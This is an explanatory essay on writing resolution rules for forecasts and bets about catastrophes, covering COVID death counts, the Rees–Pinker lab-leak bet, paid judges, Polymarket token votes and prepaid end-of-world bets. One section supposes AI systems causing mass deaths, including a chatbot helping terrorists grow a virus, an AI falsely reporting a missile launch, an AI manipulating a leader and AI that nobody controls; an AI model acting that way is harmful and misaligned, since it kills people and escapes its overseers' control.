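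The criteria also need a date for judging the outcome that falls well after the forecast period ends, because counts take time. Metaculus closed the 25-million question to new forecasts in January 2025, when the community forecast was 5%. It plans to resolve that question on 1 January 2033, a year after the period ends. It plans to resolve the question about the deadliest year on 31 December 2121, the last day of the period, when nobody will have a full count for that year.

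### Reported deaths and excess deaths

Suppose someone in 2019 had asked whether a new disease would kill at least 10 million people in 2020 and 2021. Governments reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths in those years, according to the South China Morning Post. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated the full toll at 14.9 million (range 13.3 to 16.6 million) in *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). Security Management's *Nearly 15 Million People Have Died Worldwide From COVID-19 and Related Causes* gives similar figures of 14.91 million excess deaths, 9.49 million more than governments had reported, which implies 5.42 million reported deaths. The question would resolve No on the reported count and Yes on WHO's estimate, even at the bottom of its range.

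Excess deaths are the number of people who died minus the number expected to die without the pandemic, based on earlier years. They include people who died of the virus without being diagnosed, and people who died of other conditions because hospitals had no room for them. Deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as those in road accidents, lower WHO's total. For countries with little or no data, WHO used a statistical model built on countries with better records.

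Reported deaths are available quickly and require no model, but they depend on how much a country tests and what its government is willing to admit. They suit a small outbreak that authorities can trace case by case, such as the one in the Manifold question. For a pandemic that kills millions, excess deaths are a better measure, though they come later and include indirect deaths that the words "killed by a pathogen" might seem to exclude. Excess deaths also work badly if a war or famine happens at the same time, because comparing deaths with earlier years doesn't separate the causes.

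If the threshold were 15 million, naming WHO as the source would still not be enough, because its central estimate of 14.9 million gives a No but most of the upper half of its range gives a Yes. The criteria should specify the central estimate or require the whole range to lie above the threshold. Estimates also differ between organisations. Asterisk cites an estimate by *The Economist* of 20.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2022, which would just pass Asterisk's threshold. None of these counts reaches 25 million.

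### Revisions and early settlement

WHO said it would keep updating its methods and estimates as more data arrived. Resolution criteria can use the first published figure, which comes early but may be badly wrong, or wait for a final one, which may never come. A sensible compromise is to use the latest figure available on a fixed date, perhaps a year after the deadline. If a later revision would reverse the outcome, the forecaster can note this beside the original score without changing it.

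Settling a question as soon as a disaster has clearly passed the threshold can distort a forecaster's record, because a question can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline. Suppose someone makes 100 forecasts that each give a disaster a 10% chance within ten years, and that this probability is right. After five years, about five of the disasters will have happened, and none of the other questions will have come due. A critic who scored only the settled questions would see a disaster in every case, though the forecaster had given each a 10% chance. The forecaster can announce each Yes at once, but should wait until all 100 questions have come due before calculating calibration.

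Early settlement also needs a rule for harms that stop soon after they start. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on LessWrong, covers a market on how far into a certain day someone would use a button to take down the site's front page. One commenter suggested requiring the page to stay down "for the rest of the day", so that an accidental takedown that was quickly reversed wouldn't count. McCaslin and colleagues include minimum periods in some questions. For example, AI systems that stop people from using their financial assets count only if they do so for a year or more. Their extinction question has no minimum period and requires only that the population fall below 5,000 "at any time before 2100".

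### If the source or the adjudicator disappears

Forecasting questions often fail for mundane reasons. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a forecaster check 100 questions that AI systems had written about the last months of 2025. The forecaster annulled three (cancelled them without an outcome) because the required data were missing. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the sources allowed by the criteria had never published the figures for the other two.

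Adjudicators can fail to resolve a question even when the data exist. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* cites a user who had written many of the platform's AI questions and intended to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks. Eighteen months later, the user had not done so. Over longer periods, the platform itself may close. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 97% chance of existing in 2030. Even a 3% risk of closure per decade would compound to about 26% over a century, and the question about the deadliest pandemic year runs until 2121.

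Question writers usually name a fallback in case the chosen judge or source is no longer available. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions depends on whether Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that a certain kind of advanced AI exists. If he is unavailable, a panel nominated by people who were researchers at Open Philanthropy in 2022 will decide. Other questions can be resolved using a named report "or similar", or a survey of an organisation "or its successor".

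A catastrophe may also destroy the means of recording it. A pandemic that killed 10% of humanity could stop many countries from registering deaths. If the criteria require annulling the question when the source publishes nothing, the worst outcomes will disappear from the record and the remaining questions will make the world look safer than it is. It would be better to let the adjudicator use any credible evidence if the named source fails, and to resolve the question Yes if the disaster caused the failure.

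### An AI-caused disaster killing one million people

The cause is usually the hardest thing to specify. XPT participants had to forecast how many times by 2050 a pathogen escaping from a laboratory would kill at least 1,000 people. Because the origin of an outbreak might remain uncertain, as with COVID-19, the organisers planned to ask a panel of experts how likely it was that each outbreak came from a laboratory. An outbreak judged 30% likely to have come from one would count as 0.3 of an event. The median biorisk expert expected 0.5 events and the median superforecaster 0.68. Uncertainty about the origin of COVID-19 also complicates a bet on a biological disaster between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

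People may agree on what happened and still disagree about whether AI caused it. On another Manifold question, *Will an AI system design a pathogen*, one trader asked whether a Yes required robots that could do laboratory work, since humans still have to do the experiments. Another described humans as agents of the AI, carrying out experiments it designed and reporting the results to it.

Here is a first attempt at criteria for an AI-caused disaster:

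- An event begins between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2040 and kills at least one million people within 12 months.
- The count is the central estimate of excess deaths in the latest WHO figures on 31 December 2042. If WHO has published none, the adjudicators choose the best estimate available.
- An AI system is software that uses a model trained on data to produce advice, plans or actions.
- AI caused the disaster if at least three of five adjudicators think it more likely than not that a million or more of the deaths would not have happened without an AI system.
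- The event counts whether or not any person intended the deaths.
- If an adjudicator cannot serve, the others choose a replacement.

Other definitions of cause are possible. McCaslin and colleagues' extinction question requires AI to be "a proximate cause", which usually means a cause closely connected to the harm. On one strict reading, the AI itself must take the last step. Another of their questions resolves yes if a current or former official of a nuclear power blames an AI system for a malfunction or launch involving that country's nuclear weapons. The table applies these tests to three invented disasters.

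| Disaster | Would a million or more have survived without AI? | Did AI take the last step? | Would an official blame AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group uses a chatbot to solve problems in growing a virus, then releases it and kills two million | Only if the group could not have solved them otherwise | No, people released the virus | Probably |
| An AI system controlling a power grid wrongly shuts it down in winter, and 1.2 million die | Yes, unless an ordinary control system would also have failed | Yes | Perhaps, though the operator may share the blame |
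| During a border war, an AI system falsely reports a missile launch, a leader orders a nuclear strike, and five million die | Only if the leader would not have attacked anyway | No, the leader gave the order | Probably, because it protects the leader |

The draft criteria work best for the power grid, but even there they need a clearer comparison. "Without an AI system" might mean that the grid had an older control system, human operators or nothing. The adjudicators should compare the disaster with what would probably have happened if the people involved had used the best available alternative to AI. They would also have to check that the controller used a trained model, because ordinary automation can cause the same accident.

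In the terrorist case, the adjudicators would need to know what the group could have done with textbooks and search engines alone. If all five thought there was a 40% chance that the group needed the chatbot, the question would resolve No, despite a substantial chance that AI had made two million deaths possible. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control may also say they never meant a terrorist attack, while someone who fears misuse will say they meant exactly that. The question writer should ask separate questions about disasters that a person intended and those that no person did.

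The war is the hardest case because AI was one factor among several. Relying on an official's statement would settle the question quickly, but officials have reasons to blame a machine, and the company that built it has reasons to deny responsibility. The last-step test gives a clear No, but it would also give a No if an AI had manipulated a leader into starting a war. The draft's test is better, though the adjudicators would have to judge whether the leader would have attacked without the false alarm, and they might never see the relevant documents.

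A score can reflect uncertainty about causes, as the XPT's does with laboratory leaks. In the last bullet on cause, the author could replace the vote with the adjudicators' average probability. If that average is 0.4, x in the Brier formula is 0.4 instead of 0 or 1, and a forecaster who said 10% has a squared gap of 0.09. Under a vote that set x to 0, as if AI had clearly played no part, the same forecaster's squared gap would be 0.01. On Manifold, *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends something similar for events that only partly happened, such as deciding that an outcome "counts as 75% YES".

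### Exact criteria and loose criteria

Exact criteria make an outcome easy to judge, but they can fail to measure the original concern. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed an expert who suggested asking whether countries would involve AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The final question can resolve Yes if AI is a main concern among mainstream nuclear-risk experts and US government spending on AI is at least 0.1% of GDP. Both could be true without AI having any role in launching a weapon.

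Another expert was worried about powerful AI systems wrecking democracies and other institutions. The criteria require an AI system that reaches certain test scores and revenue, along with a sign of social decline, such as a 30% fall in trust in the police in the EU countries that belong to the OECD. They do not require AI to have caused the decline, so a fall caused by a police scandal would count. This spares the adjudicator a difficult judgement, but makes the answer less informative about AI.

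Extinction also has an exact threshold, but a question about it may miss much of what people fear. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds at least two faults with defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction. One is that humanity will inevitably die out at some point, and another is that the definition leaves out an unrecoverable collapse. If 100,000 people survived such a collapse, the XPT's extinction question would resolve No.

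Loose criteria can match the feared event more closely, but they leave more to the adjudicator. The title of Anthony's question on Metaculus refers to "a significant bioterror attack by 2025". On its own, "significant" might or might not cover the 1984 attack in Oregon in which followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars with salmonella, making about 750 people ill and killing nobody. If a panel decides, forecasters must also predict the panel's views. McCaslin and colleagues' question about extinction-level pathogens, for instance, requires at least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists to agree that someone will probably be able to make one within 70 years, so the answer may depend on who chooses the panel.

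Precise criteria also take work to write. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of ambiguity agrees that the average Manifold question is far too vague, but argues that many people would not ask questions if everyone had to be as precise as Metaculus. The work is worthwhile for a forecast that will guide a large grant or settle a bet. The author can write exact rules for the clear cases and leave the rest to a named panel. Before publishing, the author should try to think of a harmless event that would count as a Yes and a terrible one that would count as a No, and revise the criteria if either is easy to imagine.

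### How often platforms annul questions

Even careful platforms have to cancel some questions. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%. They estimated a rate of 3.9% for their own AI-written questions, after the forecaster annulled three of the 100 questions checked. They present this as evidence that their system matches or exceeds human authors, but with so few questions the plausible range is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rate could be as high as Metaculus'.

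The annulment rate also depends on how carefully someone checks. When AI systems resolved all 1,499 questions in the study, they annulled five, or 0.3%. The forecaster's 3% came from checking a random 100 of the same questions more closely, for an average of 13 minutes each. Some of the AI systems had accepted search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. They had particular trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened, because a lack of news reports proves little about an event that few people would report.

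Neither 8% nor 3.9% is a rate for catastrophe questions. Some catastrophe questions should be easier to resolve, because a huge death toll would be easier to notice than a minor regulatory decision. But the questions in the study covered less than three months, while many catastrophe questions run for decades and depend on a disputed cause, so question writers will probably need their fallback rules more often.

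## Deciding disputed outcomes

The astronomer Martin Rees has warned since 2002 that biotechnology could let a small group, or even one person, cause a catastrophe. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. In 2017, the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him, with $400 going to the winner's charity. COVID-19 killed well over a million people in 2020, but neither man could say who had won.

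### The Rees–Pinker bet

Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and that governments would enforce safety rules about as well as they enforce drug laws. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Pinker replied that people take pessimists more seriously than optimists, and that very few of those who want senseless destruction could engineer a pathogen. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), which the two wrote together, Rees explains that he worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, since Pinker would otherwise have refused it.

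The bettors had agreed to count casualties using the highest figure from WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a British health body, excluding indirect deaths. This part of the agreement worked. In *Wuhan wager*, the science writer Matt Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December, so deaths alone passed the threshold in the second half of the year.

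But they had not agreed how to decide what caused a disaster. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed at once by email to wait, because nobody could rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied coronaviruses in the city where the pandemic began. By June, they thought the bet might never be settled.

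The website UnHerd called the bet arguably "the most significant wager of the century so far" and argued that a laboratory origin would be a reason to listen to people like Rees rather than Pinker. One outcome can't show that much, because Pinker had accepted that such catastrophes could happen and had bet only that none would happen by the deadline.

In 2022, Rees and Pinker agreed on a new rule. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that COVID-19 more likely than not came from a laboratory. They took the rule from a Metaculus forecasting question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) writes that the rule rescued a "too-vague-to-settle bet". He remembers waiting for Metaculus to set up the question, but it had opened in February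 2020, almost a year before the bet came due.

As the new deadline approached, Ridley went through the 11 agencies on the list. Public Health England no longer existed. The CDC and the European, Canadian, Korean, Japanese, Singaporean, Hong Kong and German agencies had taken no position. He saw no chance that China's agency would blame a Chinese laboratory, and thought that WHO would follow China's lead.

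Metaculus resolved the question No in January 2025, when the community forecast was 1%, so Pinker won. But a few weeks earlier, Pinker had told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a laboratory, so both men thought the disaster Rees predicted had probably happened.

Pinker defends this result in his letter. He argues that a scientist should keep adjusting a belief as evidence arrives, but a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline. He adds that his winning the bet does not answer the scientific question. This is a reasonable defence of keeping to the agreed rule, but it doesn't show that the rule was a good one.

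### When official bodies stay silent

The agencies' statements were a more easily observed proxy for the disputed fact. Under the new rule, even if there was a laboratory origin, Rees could win only if two agencies declared it. If Pinker's 0.6 probability of a laboratory origin was right, and there was a 50% chance in 2022 that two agencies would declare such an origin if it were true, the rule would have cut Rees's chance of winning the even-odds bet from 60% to 30%. Metaculus forecasters ended at a 1% chance of Rees winning. Using the same 0.6, that implies at most a 1.7% chance (0.01 ÷ 0.6) that two agencies would declare a laboratory origin if it were true, though by then they had almost no time left.

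Metaculus' *Before 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim that China* (2020) asked whether two agencies would accuse China of deliberately misreporting infections. It also resolved No, which suggests that the silence was not limited to the laboratory theory.

Rees would have had a better chance if the bet had relied on different agencies, but he might still have lost. On 25 January 2025, less than four weeks after the deadline, the CIA released an assessment that the virus most likely came from a laboratory. *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reports that the agency had low confidence in this finding. The CIA is not a public health agency, so an earlier release would not have helped Rees. A rule based on intelligence agencies might not have helped him either. Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations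 support* (2021) asked whether most of them would favour a laboratory leak over a natural origin, and it resolved No on 1 January 2025.

WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens published its report on 27 June 2025. The group leaned towards an animal origin for COVID-19 but did not rule out a laboratory leak. A trader quotes the announcement of the report on Manifold's market *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?*. Researchers have kept arguing since the report, and in August 2026 Weissman (2026) was still revising a paper on the evidence.

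The Manifold market has no fixed deadline, so it doesn't need a proxy for the answer. It will resolve only when its creator is at least 98% confident of the answer and expects no more important evidence soon, which the creator thinks will probably take many years. This rule ties the result closely to what actually happened, but two people who bet under it may not live to see the bet settled. In February 2026, traders put the probability of a laboratory origin at 27%.

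Organisers can also score people on what other forecasters will believe. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *[Experimental] Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* paired an unscored question about the origin with a scored one about the crowd's average answer on 1 October 2021. The scored kind of question always gets an answer on time. But forecasters could improve their scores by giving insincere answers to the unscored question, and the organisers could only ask them not to.

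### Clauses that would have helped in 2017

Rees and Pinker could have avoided most of the dispute over their bet without foreseeing COVID-19, since the cause of any accidental release might be uncertain. The table's left column lists what their terms left open, and the right column suggests wording they could have used.

| Left open in 2017 | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Whether "bioerror" covers the escape of a natural virus | "A bioerror is any accidental infection arising from research, whether or not anyone has altered the pathogen." |
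| Who decides the cause | "Each bettor names one scientist, and those two choose a third." |
| How sure they must be | "Rees wins if at least two of the three think an attack or bioerror more likely than not." |
| When they decide | "The three vote on 31 December 2023, using the evidence available that day." |
| What happens if they cannot decide | "If fewer than two reach that view, Pinker wins." |

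The last clause favours Pinker, as the 2022 rule did, because Rees carries the burden of proof. With this clause, though, Rees could have weighed the disadvantage before accepting the bet. He would also have dealt with three people who had a duty to answer, rather than 11 agencies with no reason to. With these clauses, the bet would have ended a year earlier, though nobody can say who would have won.

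If a bet depends on what caused an event, its terms must also be fair to the sceptic. Had Rees needed to show only that a laboratory origin was "plausible", Pinker could have lost the bet over a natural pandemic that happened to start near a laboratory.

### Leaving it to the host

Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a bet is over if both bettors are alive and agree on who won. If they disagree, or one has died, the foundation, which runs the Long Bets site, decides. Rees and Pinker settled their bet themselves, so the foundation did not have to decide it.

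The host also takes the money at the start, which removes the risk that the loser refuses to pay. Each side pays at least $200, and the foundation invests it until the bet ends. Ridley imagined Rees writing a cheque for $400, but $400 is the sum of two minimum stakes, and under these rules both sides would have paid years earlier. Bets must last at least two years, bettors must use their real names, and both sides must publish their arguments, so later readers can see why each expected to win.

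The rules are less suitable for warnings about unlikely disasters because every bet is at even odds, with no partial wins. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance has good reason to warn people, but would expect to lose such a bet. The foundation says that a win-or-lose result forces bettors to be clear about their terms, but Rees and Pinker's terms were still unclear.

jefftk (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, asks how confident bettors must be before a Long Bet raises more for their charity than investing the stake for it directly. The foundation keeps half the investment growth, which raises the answer above 50%. Suppose investments grow by 5% a year for ten years. A $200 donation would become about $326, while the two $200 stakes, growing at 2.5%, would become about $512. The bettor therefore needs a 64% chance of winning (326 ÷ 512), assuming that the opponent's charity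 is worth nothing to her.

The host could also collapse, embezzle the money or make a flagrantly wrong decision, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, though he notes that its finances looked healthy. For a small bet between people who trust each other, a lasting host that cares about its reputation is probably enough.

### Paying judges to hear a debate

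A much larger bet on the same question ended in a reasoned verdict. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that tries to answer disputed questions by assigning a probability to each piece of evidence and combining the probabilities. Rootclaim concluded that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer who had studied the origin of the virus as a hobby, accepted.

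According to Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*, the two debaters advertised for judges on a forum for readers of his blog. They agreed on an entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Over three video sessions, the two sides argued about the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to combine the evidence, and answered questions from the judges and each other. The judges then gave separate verdicts, and either could have declared a draw. Both decided in favor of Miller, who had argued for an animal origin, and published their reasons, one of them in 30,000 words.

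Miller was risking a large part of his savings. He guessed that a fair judge had an 80% chance of siding with him, so if the two judges' votes were independent, the chance of both going against him was 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The true risk was probably higher, because both judges heard the same debate and a bad performance might have lost him both votes.

The verdict did not persuade Wilf, whose team raised its probability of a laboratory leak by the end of the debate. He complained that Miller's memory and speed gave him an advantage on video, and wanted future debates to be in writing, with more feedback from the judges. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, also objects to how the judges handled the probabilities. He writes that his side avoided extreme probabilities to allow for its own mistakes, while Miller did not, so a judge who averaged the two would favour Miller.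 Miller had put the chance that a leaked virus would first appear at the Wuhan market at 1 in 10,000. Wilf said he could have claimed a 1 in a million chance that a certain feature of the virus had evolved naturally, but used 1 in 20.

Both judges described their calculations as secondary to their ordinary reasoning, so this fault is less serious than it would be if they had relied on averages. Alexander also later acknowledged, in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, that Miller had meant some of his most extreme odds as mockery. The wider problem is that people reached very different numbers. Alexander compared six people's calculations, including his own, and found that they differed by up to 23 orders of magnitude, and by a factor of 50 even without Wilf's and Miller's.

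Paid judges give an answer about the virus itself, which the agencies never did. If Rees and Pinker had used these two judges, Pinker would still have won, but the reason would have been the judges' view that the virus came from animals. The judges' fees would have been 25 times what Rees and Pinker staked, however, so this method only makes sense for large bets. It also needs capable people who are still undecided about the subject. Wilf accepted a similar challenge about vaccines from the entrepreneur Steve Kirsch, and when Alexander wrote, the two had spent a year trying to agree on judges.

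Challengers who judge their own challenges are much less trustworthy. Alexander recalls that the Institute for Historical Review, a Holocaust-denial group, offered $50,000 for proof that the Holocaust happened. An Auschwitz survivor described seeing the Nazis lead his family to the gas chambers, but the group refused to accept his proof, and he had to sue to win.

### Letting platform staff decide

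Forecasting platforms cannot hold a debate for every question, so someone usually has to decide more quickly. To resolve as Yes, Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) required a finding, before June 2022, that the virus came from a laboratory in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan. Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous in December 2021. The community forecast was 37%, with 205 participants.

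The question needed only one government body to reach a conclusion, so resolving it didn't require a consensus. But the word "conclude" left unclear how confident the body must be. One reader could count the CIA's later finding of "most likely" as a conclusion, while another could say that its low confidence ruled it out. The question about a majority of intelligence organisations was easier to resolve because it required a count.

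Staff can apply the same standards to thousands of questions, and they have no reason to prefer one answer if they have not bet on it. They can also annul a question when its wording gives no good answer. Annulling it is better than inventing a precise meaning afterwards, although any forecasters who correctly predicted what the government would say get no credit.

### Votes by token holders

On Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, anyone's proposed outcome can be challenged, and the dispute can then go to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. Holders with more tokens get more votes. One such vote, in June 2026, concerned a market on whether Strategy, a company formerly called MicroStrategy that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May.

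Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June, in a regulatory filing. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket dispute over Strategy's May bitcoin sale* (2026) reports that traders twice challenged a proposed resolution of No before the question went to a vote. UMA token holders chose No with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). That result makes sense only if both the sale and public evidence of it had to exist by the deadline. A question about a catastrophe with a year-end deadline could fail in the same way if a laboratory accident happened in December but investigators didn't confirm it until January.

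A large majority is little reassurance, because some voters may have money on the answer. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 Polymarket disputes and found that, in 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the market they were deciding. All of those voters voted in line with their bets. This does not prove that they voted dishonestly, since someone who sincerely expected a No might both bet and vote that way. But even sincere voters should not decide disputes in which they stand to gain from the result.

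Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that at least one voter held a stake in nearly one in five disputes, or more than 300, a much lower share than 36 in 50. The two counts may cover different periods or link accounts in different ways. Yellow also reports that the ten largest accounts controlled more than half the votes in most disputes. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, describes a Wall Street Journal analysis that also found voters with positions in the markets they decided.

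Polymarket replies that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote, and that the system spreads authority instead of leaving it with one company. Token votes are also quick, and the public record of transactions let journalists look for conflicts of interest. These advantages matter for a market with a huge number of contracts, but they do not outweigh the problem of letting bettors vote on a disputed catastrophe, where the evidence takes months to read and a few large traders could gain millions.

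### Who declares victory

Scott Alexander declared victory in a bet nearly three years before it was due to end. In June 2022, he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would master "compositionality", the ability to put the parts of a scene together as instructed. They agreed on five prompts, including one for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. On 1 June 2025, they would give the prompts to the best available model, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if three of the five prompts each produced at least one image that was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, Gwern would judge.

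That September, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed, with three out of five prompts correct. Because Imagen would not draw people, he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He accepted an image of a robot in a small hat as a farmer, reasoning that the model would have drawn a human farmer just as well. He was stricter about the number of attempts. Another Google model, Parti, got two prompts right, but he did not count a third because the correct image was its 11th, one over the limit.

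After readers objected to Alexander's claim, Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI systems, asked ten of them to check Imagen's pictures. Only the picture with a cat in a top hat clearly passed. The graders split evenly on whether a llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. They also noticed that "a robot in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" could mean that either the robot or the cat is wearing the hat. Alexander withdrew his claim.

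The company tested newer models in January 2024 and awarded two out of five. Forecasters had expected Alexander to win by then. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would succeed "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" (Chen was the head of Surge AI). The community forecast was 90%, so the squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.81. Forecasters had to predict both the technology and how strict Chen would be, and some angry traders on prediction markets blamed him personally.

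Other people's grades differed too. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave that model four out of five, while Alexander gave three to a related set of its pictures. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model produced acceptable images for all five prompts. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that Gwern agreed Alexander had won, though Gwern had to allow for a yellow tint to count the basketball as red.

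Alexander was right about the technology but wrong to claim victory in 2022, because the terms set one date for the test and did not provide for an early win. If bettors can claim victory at any time, each new model gives them another chance to win on a generous reading. Some bettors judge fairly against their own interests, as the economist Bryan Caplan did in a bet on AI and his own exams, but the terms should not depend on this. They should specify whether early claims are allowed and require an outsider to confirm any such claim before anyone announces a result.

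In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the psychologist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had met the terms of the bet but denied that this showed AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander's own post gives Marcus some support, because the winning model still got some details wrong when Alexander asked it for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key.

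## Betting on the end of the world

Unlike the bet between Alexander and Vitor, a bet on human extinction can't be settled if extinction happens, because both parties will be dead. Suppose a believer expects AI to kill everyone before 2030, a sceptic does not, and each bets the other $100. If humanity survives, the believer pays $100. If it doesn't, she wins the bet but can't collect. She can lose money but can't gain any, so she should turn the bet down even if she is 99% sure that she is right.

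A prepaid bet gets around this by having the sceptic pay first:

1. The two agree on a sum, a repayment, a date and a definition of the end of the world.
2. The sceptic pays the believer the sum at once.
3. The believer spends it while she still can.
4. If the world survives to the agreed date, the believer repays a larger sum, usually adjusted for inflation.
5. If the world ends, the believer has had the use of the money and nobody collects the debt.

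The economist Garett Jones, writing on Econlib (2012), called this kind of bet an "uninsurance policy", because the believer in catastrophe collects a premium now and pays out only if things turn out fine. In his example, someone who expects US government bonds to be worthless in 12 years takes $1 today from someone who disagrees. Jones thought a promise to repay $2 should be enough if the believer could offer collateral that the sceptic could seize, and maybe $4 if not. He thought the believer would mainly struggle to convince anyone that she would repay. When a reader asked how the idea compared with an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, Gwern replied that it might even be "economics folklore".

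### Three bets and their terms

In the best-known bet of this kind, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. The largest of the three bets below dates from 2024, when Vasco Grilo, a donor who had become sceptical about spending on existential risk, put up €10,000 against Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about AI. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) gives the terms and Grilo's reasoning. Caplan later made a smaller bet with Colbourn, on the same terms as Yudkowsky's, and announced it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026).

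| | Caplan–Yudkowsky | Grilo–Colbourn | Caplan–Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year agreed | 2017 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Sceptic pays now | $100 | €10,000 | $250 |
| Believer repays, plus inflation | $200 | €20,000 | $500 |
| World must survive until | 1 January 2030 | End of 2027 | 1 January 2030 |
| Length | 13 years | 3.67 years | Under 4 years |
| Sceptic's yearly return above inflation, if repaid | 5.5% | 21% | At least 19% |

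Under the 2017 terms, the world has not ended "if there are still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan therefore wins unless practically everyone is gone, and Yudkowsky would still owe $200 if AI killed 99% of humanity.

For Yudkowsky to win, the end must also come from AI that nobody controls, such as a powerful AI that someone built and turned loose. Caplan would win if someone deliberately used an obedient AI to wipe out humanity, or if an asteroid killed everyone in 2029. He says he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, because he couldn't collect his winnings in any of those cases.

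The two men also planned for several problems of the kind that caught Rees and Pinker unprepared. A third party acceptable to both decides unclear cases, and they will find another inflation index if the official one becomes unreliable. If Yudkowsky dies, the debt passes to his main heir, if that heir inherits more than $200 from him. As long as everyone still seems to be alive, neither side can argue that the world is a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them.

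Grilo's €10,000 went to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, not to Colbourn. Colbourn had told him that human-level AI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer the €20,000, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024, in January 2028. The money will go to Grilo or an organisation of his choice, which he expects to be The Humane League, an animal welfare charity. If Grilo dies first, it goes to the organisation he named last.

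### The break-even probability

Let p be the believer's probability that the world will end before the agreed date, R the amount she repays for each dollar she receives, T the length of the bet in years, and r the interest rate at which she could borrow, after inflation. At that rate, a dollar now is worth (1 + r)^T dollars at the end of the bet. She repays R only if the world survives, so her average repayment is (1 − p)R. She gains on average if

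(1 − p)R < (1 + r)^T

and breaks even when

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / R

For the 2017 bet, R is 2 and T is 13. At an interest rate of 2%, 1.02^13 is about 1.29, so the break-even probability is 1 − 1.29/2, or about 35%. The table gives break-even probabilities at other rates, treating Caplan's bet with Colbourn as three and a half years long.

| Interest rate after inflation | Caplan–Yudkowsky | Grilo–Colbourn | Caplan–Colbourn |
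|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% | 41% |
| 10% | Believer always gains | 29% | 30% |

The bet that Alexander described as even odds has a break-even probability of 50% only if interest is zero. At 10% interest, Yudkowsky would come out ahead even if he were certain that the world would survive, because repaying double after 13 years costs less than repaying a loan at that rate. Caplan recognised this, writing that he saw the bet mainly as one on interest rates staying below 5.5% after inflation, the rate at which he could have doubled his $100 by investing it instead.

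The two bets with Colbourn are better tests of belief because interest matters much less over four years than over 13. They are also better deals for the sceptic. Caplan points out that he will now double his money in less than four years, even though anyone worried about AI should think he is more likely to lose in 2026 than he was in 2017, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

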